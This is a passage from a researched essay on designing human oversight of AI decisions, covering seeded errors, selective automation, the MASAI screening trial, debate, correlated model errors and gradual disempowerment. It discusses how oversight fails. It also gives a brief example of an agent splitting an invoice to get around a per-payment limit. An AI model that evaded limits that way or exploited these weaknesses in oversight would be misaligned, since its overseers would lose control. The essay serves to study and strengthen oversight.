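The scheme also fails if she can recognise the seeds. She would correct those and ignore the other 95% of files, and the bank would record a catch rate of 100% while real errors went through. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make seeds. An employer can alter correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers, but the alterations have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes. It can also reuse mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These look authentic, but the employer needs a stock of them, and they may not resemble a newer AI's mistakes. With either kind, she should be able to spot a seed only by checking the output. Airports have the same difficulty, because some projected images look artificial.

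A seeded error must never take effect. If the officer misses a planted refusal and the software sends the letter, the bank has wronged a real applicant to test its staff. Copies of closed cases are the safest seeds, because nobody is waiting for the outcome. If the bank alters a live file, its software has to block the planted result whatever the officer decides, restore the real recommendation and send the file for a proper review. The bank should also keep seeds out of its statistics and the data it uses to build the next scoring system. Threat image projection avoids most of these problems because the bomb exists only on the screen.

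Yin and colleagues tested their payment scheme in simulations of people labelling survey and protein data. Combined with a method for choosing which items to label, the scheme reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% for the survey data and about 70% for the protein data. But the simulated reviewers responded to pay exactly as the formula assumes, so the results don't show how real reviewers would respond.

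An employer can also use seeded errors to decide how much checking to pay for. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment caught 32% of seeded errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, 48% with three lookups, and 100% with nine, which covered every line. A bank could vary how long its officers have for each file and measure what share of seeded errors they catch.

### Letting the machine decide some cases alone

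Seeding keeps people alert by making errors more common in the cases they check. Selective automation can do the same by removing the cases where the machine is nearly always right.

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study offers a method for choosing which cases to remove from human review. Let *x* be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. The estimates must be *calibrated*, which means that, for example, 80% of the statements the AI rates at 80% are true. If the AI decides alone, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see *x*. The AI should decide alone wherever *V*(*x*) is lower than the AI's accuracy. The designer has to measure *V*(*x*) but doesn't need to know why people make mistakes.

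To estimate *V*(*x*), Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each. Participants saw the estimate from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. When the AI was completely undecided (*x* = 0.5), they were right 62% of the time. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following the AI. A second experiment, with 2,000 other people, compared several policies. The times in this table are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw:

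| What the AI decided alone | What people saw on the rest | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No AI estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Nothing | The AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Confident cases | No individual AI estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Confident cases | The AI's estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Everything | – | 73.3% | None |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with showing people the AI's estimate every time, and took less than half as much of their time. People still contributed, since the best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. They also had good reason to pay attention, because in the cases left to them, the AI's best guess would have been wrong at least 31% of the time.

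As AI improves, human review may add almost nothing to the results. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, but the results would be only negligibly better than if the AI judged them all. The estimate applies to this task, in which people and the AI judge the same short statements.

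Selective automation is dangerous when the AI is confident and wrong, because nobody looks at those cases. Its confidence estimates may be well calibrated when a bank installs it but become less accurate as applicants change. The bank can guard against this by sending a random sample of the confident cases to human reviewers, without telling them which cases the AI was confident about.

The strongest evidence from real practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read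 those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that appeared after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

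The first row shows *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. AusDoc's headline presents the difference as a 12% cut, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was more than 20% worse on this measure, and they ruled that out. The evidence for better detection is stronger, because chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference as large as the one in the second row. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers.

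MASAI supports using AI to decide which mammograms are worth a second reading. It doesn't show that AI can safely clear women on its own, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial introduced the scores and the help with detection together, so its results can't separate their effects.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Breast screening involves one main decision per woman, but an AI agent that needs approval for every command can require hundreds of decisions in a single job, and people approve most of the dangerous commands. An organisation can replace many of these requests with one decision about a plan, a budget or a set of permissions.

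Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers. The finance manager could approve 200 payments one at a time, or she could approve a list of suppliers and their account numbers, a total of $50,000 for the week, and access to one bank account. The payment software would then block any payment outside those limits, however many the agent had already made. Because she would be making one decision instead of 200, she could spend half an hour on it.

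The limits have to cover what she is worried about. If she caps each payment at $1,000 but sets no total, the agent can split a $10,000 invoice into ten payments. A mistake in a large decision can also do more damage than one in a small decision. If the approved list has the wrong account number for a supplier, every payment to that supplier would go to the wrong account.

The evidence for this arrangement is mostly indirect. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which researchers divided AI data analyses into subgoals and assumptions that users could edit. Users became better at verifying and steering the work. This supports showing people a plan in parts they can change, but the study didn't compare approving plans with approving individual steps.

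Large decisions can still arrive faster than people can examine them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes capping the amount of work that institutions admit for review. If *V* items arrive in a period, each needs *L* minutes of proper review, and reviewers have *C* minutes in total, real review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

The five reviewers in an earlier example had time for 50 items a day, but 105 arrived. Under a cap, the agents would stop after 50 items and wait. The company would lose the other 55, including some good work, but its reviewers would have time to examine everything that took effect.

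Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the load keeps growing, whereas a cap on the load stops the growth. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year and just fits the available time at the start, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. Even a one-time 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years if growth continues at the same rate.

The cap must limit the amount of review work, not just the number of items, or people will submit fewer but longer ones. Naito compares a patent application with 3 claims and a 10-page specification to one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references. His system would estimate the work from features that software can count, because judging the content would take up the reviewers' time or require another AI.

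Unlike a company that can tell its own agents to wait, a patent office can't easily turn the public away. Japan received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. In 2026, the preprint site arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Such limits also delay careful authors and may hold up urgent submissions. In Naito's own simulation, which uses assumed figures, his design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if the effect on the load faded within about six years.

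### Time, authority and expertise

A reviewer who has enough time also needs to know how to use it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that had graded students' answers. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

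Most of the graders began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated or useless. They later thought it would be better to focus on answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and cases where the AI's strictness might make a student fail.

Regrading is a thorough way to find wrong marks, though Faas and colleagues see it as a sign that people had fallen back into their old role. The workshops didn't measure how many errors each approach caught. The problem was that the task needed more time than people had. If a university wants tutors to check only a sample, it should tell them so and choose the sample for them, partly at random, because tutors can't know in advance where all the AI's errors are.

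The tutors' feelings also affected which errors they looked for. One felt bad about taking marks away from students, and another was happier looking for answers that the AI had marked too harshly. A university that relied on the second tutor might learn little about answers that the AI had marked too generously.

Two of the groups designed a screen with no "accept" button for individual tests, so that tutors wouldn't feel obliged to regrade each one. This might make the job more bearable, but the university would need another way to record which tests someone had examined.

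Studies of people at work suggest that checks get worse when reviewers work too long at a stretch or have too little time for each case. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which airport officers' detection of projected threats declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. A promotion may change other things about a job, but the result is what one would expect if rushed reviewers default to approval. Shorter spells of checking and a minimum time per case are reasonable responses, though both require more reviewers.

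Having time to review a decision helps little if refusing is harder or riskier for the reviewer than approving. The loan officer in the first section can accept a recommendation with one click but has to type a justification to override it. The bank could reduce this imbalance by asking her to justify a random sample of her approvals too. It should also protect her from blame when an override was reasonable given the information she had, even if the machine turns out to have been right.

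Call workers in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores. This is field evidence that experience, time and access to the original records help, but it doesn't show which of them matters most.

### Audits, published figures and appeals

Human review can make an AI look more accurate than it is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this "masking". Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors without adding any. The final decisions are then right 97% of the time. A manager who sees only that figure may decide that the AI no longer needs reviewers, but removing them would raise the error rate from 3% to 10%. To avoid this, the organisation has to keep the AI's original outputs and measure their accuracy separately.

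Azevedo also gives a formula for the smallest share of outputs that people must review to reach a target:

(target accuracy − AI accuracy) ÷ (AI error rate × catch rate).

With the same AI and reviewers, a target of 95% requires people to review at least 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.7), or 71%, of the outputs. If they catch only 40% of errors, the calculation gives 125%, so they would miss the target even if they reviewed everything. The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly, so reviewers who can tell which outputs are doubtful need to review fewer.

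Both calculations need a catch rate from real cases, which requires an auditor to re-examine a random sample of the outputs reviewers approved. The auditor shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision, because she might defer to it. She also shouldn't work for a manager whose bonus depends on speed. The audit should cover rejected outputs too.

Approval can't replace an audit, even as a way to motivate whoever prepares the work. *Washed Out by the Crowd* (2026) models an analyst whose report passes through later reviewers. Suppose 60% of her reports are right when she isn't careful and 90% are right when she is, and she gets $100 for each report the reviewers leave unchanged. Being careful earns her an average of $15 more per report if the reviewers correct half of the wrong reports and leave the right ones alone, but nothing extra if they approve everything.

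Publishing the audit results would let outsiders judge a check like the one in Spain. The public knows that officers there accept about 95% of risk scores, but not how many they should have changed. The published results should include the catch rate, false overrides and the number of cases each figure is based on.

Appeals can bring in facts that neither the machine nor the reviewer had. But people seldom appeal against decisions in their favour, so appeals reveal wrongful refusals much more often than wrongful approvals. An organisation with a good appeals process therefore still needs audits. It can also plant the errors that appeals uncover among later reviewers' cases to test whether they catch them.

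### Field evidence, laboratory evidence and argument

Audits and appeals are much older than AI, so experience in other areas may support them more strongly than the entry below suggests. The field evidence also varies in strength, since only MASAI was a randomised trial.

| Arrangement | Kind of evidence | What supports it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI scores to decide which cases get a second reader | Field | MASAI: less reading, better detection | The AI gives a dangerous case a low score |
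| Seeding errors to measure checking | Field | Routine use at airports; Anthropic's test of permission prompts | Reviewers recognise the seeds, or real errors are different |
| More time per case and shorter spells of checking | Field | Studies of patent examiners and airport officers | Reviewers have time but no reason to use it |
| Expertise, original records and authority to refuse | Field | Call workers in Allegheny County | New staff lack the experience, or managers punish refusals |
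| Letting the machine decide confident cases alone | Laboratory | Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiments | The machine is confident and wrong |
| Judging before seeing the machine's answer | Laboratory, with mixed results | *To Trust or to Think*; later tests found no benefit or some harm | People go through the motions or defend their first answer |
| Paying for seeded errors | Argument | Yin and colleagues' model and simulations | Reviewers recognise the seeds, or checking costs more than it saves |
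| Approving plans, budgets and permissions | Argument, with indirect laboratory support | Users verify AI analyses better when they can edit the parts | Limits are too broad, or one mistake affects every step |
| Capping the flow of cases | Argument | Naito's model | Urgent work waits, or items get longer |
| Independent audits, published figures and appeals | Argument | Azevedo's account of masking; individual cases | Auditors defer, managers chase the figures, or people don't know to appeal |

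## What is human authority for when the machine knows more?

A bank can plant an error only if it knows the right answer, and an auditor can re-examine a decision only if she can judge it. Suppose an AI advises the bank's board to move a third of its lending from shops to solar farms, based on a ten-year economic forecast that nobody at the bank could have produced or can fully follow. The directors have formal authority to refuse, but none of them can tell without help whether the plan is good.

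### Prediction and judgment

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) split a decision into prediction (estimating how likely each outcome is) and judgment (working out what each outcome is worth). On this view, the directors could leave prediction to the machine and keep judgment for themselves.

Suppose a loan to a shopkeeper earns the bank $2,000 if he repays it and loses $10,000 if he defaults. If the AI puts the chance of default at *p*, lending is worthwhile when

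(1 − *p*) × 2,000 > *p* × 10,000,

or when *p* is below one in six. A second bank thinks that keeping a local shop open is worth another $3,000, so it lends whenever *p* is below one in three. If the chance of default is 25%, the first bank should refuse and the second should lend. A more accurate forecast wouldn't settle which bank has the better values.

Judgment doesn't require a person to look at each case, though. Once the second bank has entered the $3,000, its software can apply that figure to every shopkeeper. In a later model, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), the same economists distinguish "opportunity judgment", which is recognising that something is worth starting or improving, from "payoff judgment", which is knowing which action to take in a given situation. In the model, tools that do mental work always complement opportunity judgment, but not always payoff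 judgment. An approver mostly needs payoff judgment, because someone else has already decided what to propose.

AI may also take over judgment. In Anthropic's research sessions, the best model already chose a better next step than the human most of the time. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) is subtitled "From Evaluation Scarcity to Evaluation Abundance". Jev is a TypeSafe AI model that can mark work against a list of criteria. A bank's software might infer the $3,000 from its officers' past overrides.

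If so, people can't count on being needed for their better judgment of what outcomes are worth. But a correct guess about what the directors want is still a prediction. The directors may change their minds when they see what closed shops do to a town, and the software's earlier guess is no reason to ignore them. Their claim to decide then rests on whose bank and town it is, rather than on skill.

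### Checking work that the reviewer couldn't have done

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Much of this work relies on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one. A director who couldn't build the forecast might still recognise a mistake in it if someone pointed to the relevant line.

A second AI could point out errors for the director to check. If it reports that the forecast counts the same subsidy twice, the director can look at both entries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise.

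Another method is to break the plan into parts small enough for a person to check, but a long plan has many places to go wrong. If a forecast has 200 steps and each is right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are right only about 37% of the time. A director who checks 20 steps at random has a one in ten chance of examining any given faulty step. Checking each part by itself can also miss conflicts between parts, such as two that assume different interest rates.

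In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to attack the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge can concentrate on that step instead of checking every one. This works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Two experiments compared AI debate with advice from a single AI that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history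 of supersonic aircraft. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic, which is why some groups did worse than chance at first.

| Share of human judgments that were right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman: single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro: single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro: group vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |

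Debate improved people's answers in both experiments, and the single adviser didn't. In Carro's experiment, though, the debate group started ten points lower, and its nine-point lead at the end could easily be chance. Rahman's final gap of ten points is more reliable.

The single adviser did harm because people believed it when it was wrong. Rahman's judges who had the right answer switched to the wrong one about half the time when the adviser contradicted them. But most real advisers are right more than half the time. Rahman's figures imply that judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held for more accurate advisers, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would help people more than a debate would. Debate is therefore most useful when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser.

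Carro and colleagues also tried combining several people's judgments. Their best method, which regrouped the judges' answers and counted votes with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate first added nothing. Among judges who had read a debate, 61.3% of all answers were right, but 75.0% were right when the judge's confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of answers met that threshold, so an organisation that acted on those alone would leave most questions undecided.

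Even in the best of these results, about a third of the answers were wrong, and the conditions were favourable because one debater always defended the truth. At the bank, one AI might argue for solar farms and the other for shops when the best plan is neither. The format can also distort the result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found a significant bias towards whichever debater spoke second when the two took turns. Models also argued more persuasively for what they already believed, which helps the judge only if those beliefs are true.

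Debate may also become less reliable when it is most needed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

### When the checker shares the error

An organisation could save people's time by having an AI judge the debate. When Carro and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but one small model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and most models showed no clear gain.

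A second AI is also less independent than a second person might be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Buying the two best models on the market may therefore give the bank less protection than it expects.

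A different kind of model won't necessarily catch the first model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared Jev with ordinary language models, which repeated nearly all the errors Jev had made confidently. The models may have shared training data or applied the criteria too literally, but some of the "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human graders. The data couldn't separate these causes.

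Mixing models helped in Carro's experiments. After discussion, the accuracy of seven-judge panels with different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels with seven copies of one model fell slightly. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones in the panels of copies, but wrong answers more often than right ones in the mixed panels.

The bank could also test the plan by lending to ten solar farms and comparing their repayments with the forecast. Two AI systems that make the same mistake about electricity prices will agree with each other, but the farms' accounts will show the actual prices. A trial like this takes time, and it can't test the forecast for the tenth year.

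### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 disability claims a year. A machine would get 200 of them wrong, and the agency's officials would get 600 wrong. Anyone who wants officials to decide has to explain why that is worth 400 extra mistakes. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human in the loop most strongly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works in such fields. If the machine is more accurate in those fields, letting people decide adds mistakes where they do the most harm.

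Human authority may be needed for *legitimacy*, the grounds people have for accepting a decision as rightful even if they dislike it. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron) argues that agencies should adopt tools only when the tools strengthen the agencies' legitimacy. Citizens need someone to hold responsible for how an agency treats claimants, but that person could be a minister who chose the machine, published its error rate and can withdraw it. Legitimacy requires human control over the rules and the choice of system, but it doesn't clearly require an official to decide each claim.

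A claimant may also want an answer from a responsible person. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* points out that people can respond to new arguments and information in ways that a mechanical process can't. Current language models can respond to arguments too, but they can't lose their jobs or answer to a court. Because routine human review can add mistakes, the agency could let the machine decide first and have an official hear anyone who brings new facts. The official would still have to explain the original decision, and saying that the machine is usually right wouldn't explain it. The agency might reasonably prefer a machine that makes 250 mistakes but gives reasons she can check.

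Comparing 200 mistakes with 600 also requires people to agree on what a mistake is. Suppose a claimant could work from home for a few hours a day, in severe pain. People who disagree about whether she is able to work would count the machine's mistakes differently. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and that relying on quantifiable data changes the decision itself. Greater accuracy doesn't weaken this reason for human authority, because nobody can measure accuracy until someone has chosen the standard. The reason supports letting an elected body define disability and having a person decide the claims that the definition doesn't settle, though it doesn't show that the person will decide them well.

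People may also want the ability to change course. An official's approval doesn't make a decision any easier to undo, so the agency has to keep records that let it reopen claims and keep enough practised officials to work without the machine. It needs both even if the machine is better on average, because one faulty update could make the machine refuse everyone with the same illness, while a hundred officials will make mistakes for many different reasons.

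The legal scholar Aziz Huq favours a right to a well-calibrated machine decision over a general right to a human one. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) calls his 2020 article the most systematic consideration of possible reasons for a human decision. His proposal would do less for a claimant who disputes what "correct" means than for one who mainly wants the correct result.

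### Losing influence while approvals remain

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could keep every formal power over machines and still lose influence, even if no AI seized control. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Some states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are already less responsive to their citizens. If AI did most of the work, the same could happen in every state.

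Competition would drive the change, because a company that kept strict human oversight would lose business to rivals that delegated more. Companies that grew rich this way could lobby for weaker rules, and governments would fear falling behind other countries. A minister might still sign every law, so a count of her signatures would show no change, even if an AI had proposed and drafted each law and explained it to her. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the complexity of legislation.

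They regard compulsory human oversight as a stopgap, because the more value it sacrifices, the more reason companies and countries have to evade it. Their longer-term remedies include faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for people's interests, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

This is an argument about incentives, with no estimate of how likely the outcome is. The critical essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. Human owners would collect the income from AI, and governments could tax it. The leaders of a few countries and companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading and agree to stop. The essay therefore predicts that power will concentrate in a few people unless AI is *misaligned*, meaning it doesn't pursue what people want. It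 also argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good for people because they are often selfish and incompetent.

*Also very rough response*, a reply to the essay, argues that the danger remains even if AI is aligned in the common sense of doing what its developer wants and approves, and that only a much more ambitious alignment, with the considered wishes of humanity, would remove it. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "aligned" means. The outcome the essay expects would comfort few people, since most would lose their influence whether it passed to machines or to a small elite.

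*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kulveit's account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and that it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, resist and perhaps come into serious conflict over AI. History supports him, but workers have often resisted by withholding their labour, a tactic that loses force once employers don't need that labour. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about that, resistance will work better early than late.

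### Governing without reviewing each decision

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people can keep control without approving every action. In most settings, they say, requiring such approval removes much of the benefit of automation, so it either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe alternative. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, automatic stops and actions that people can reverse. They expect more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing how it does so.

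Directors who can't follow a forecast could still govern this way. They could cap solar lending at 5% of the total for the first two years, halt it automatically if defaults pass 3%, and have outside auditors check the accounts. If the forecast is wrong, the limits will contain much of the loss.

Narayanan and Kapoor assume there are few real tasks in which AI alone will far outperform people who use AI. The experiments in which people with AI did worse than AI alone are evidence against this, although most of them involved choosing a single answer rather than running an organisation. Kulveit's worry can also apply to the rules themselves. If the AI proposes the 5% cap, chooses the warning signs and writes the auditors' report, the directors may be rubber-stamping rules instead of loans. Rules preserve human control only if people understand them and can find out from an independent source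 whether the system follows them.

### Which decisions to keep

Two cases show where these views differ. In the first, the bank moves into solar farms. In the second, an AI proposes that a laboratory create mirror bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Some biologists fear that immune systems might not recognise such organisms. The writers above don't discuss either case, so the entries are inferences from their arguments.

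| View | What people decide at the bank | What people decide in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Machines predict and people judge | What a surviving shop or a tonne of avoided carbon is worth | How much danger a possible medical benefit justifies |
| Human authority has value apart from accuracy | The rules for refusing loans, and the reply to a customer who objects | Whether anyone may create an organism that nobody could recall |
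| Influence can drain away | Enough of the lending that the bank still depends on people | Enough of the research that scientists could continue without the AI |
| People can govern through rules | Lending limits, automatic stops and audits | Permitted experiments, containment and inspections |
| Well-aligned AI should take over | Whether the evidence of alignment is good enough | The same |

They disagree most about whether officers should decide individual loans. Someone who worries about people losing influence might keep officers deciding some loans even if a machine would decide them better, because a bank that needs no officers has less reason to listen to people. Someone who would govern through rules sees little value in this if the officers approve everything.

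The bacteria are a harder case because the biologists who decide may depend on AI even to estimate the danger. They can have different models debate it and independent experts examine the disputed points, but they may still be unable to tell who is right. Their decision should then depend on how much harm each mistake would do. If the directors wrongly approve ten solar farms, the bank loses some money and stops. If the biologists wrongly refuse, they lose some years of research and can reconsider, but if they wrongly approve, they may be unable to correct the mistake.
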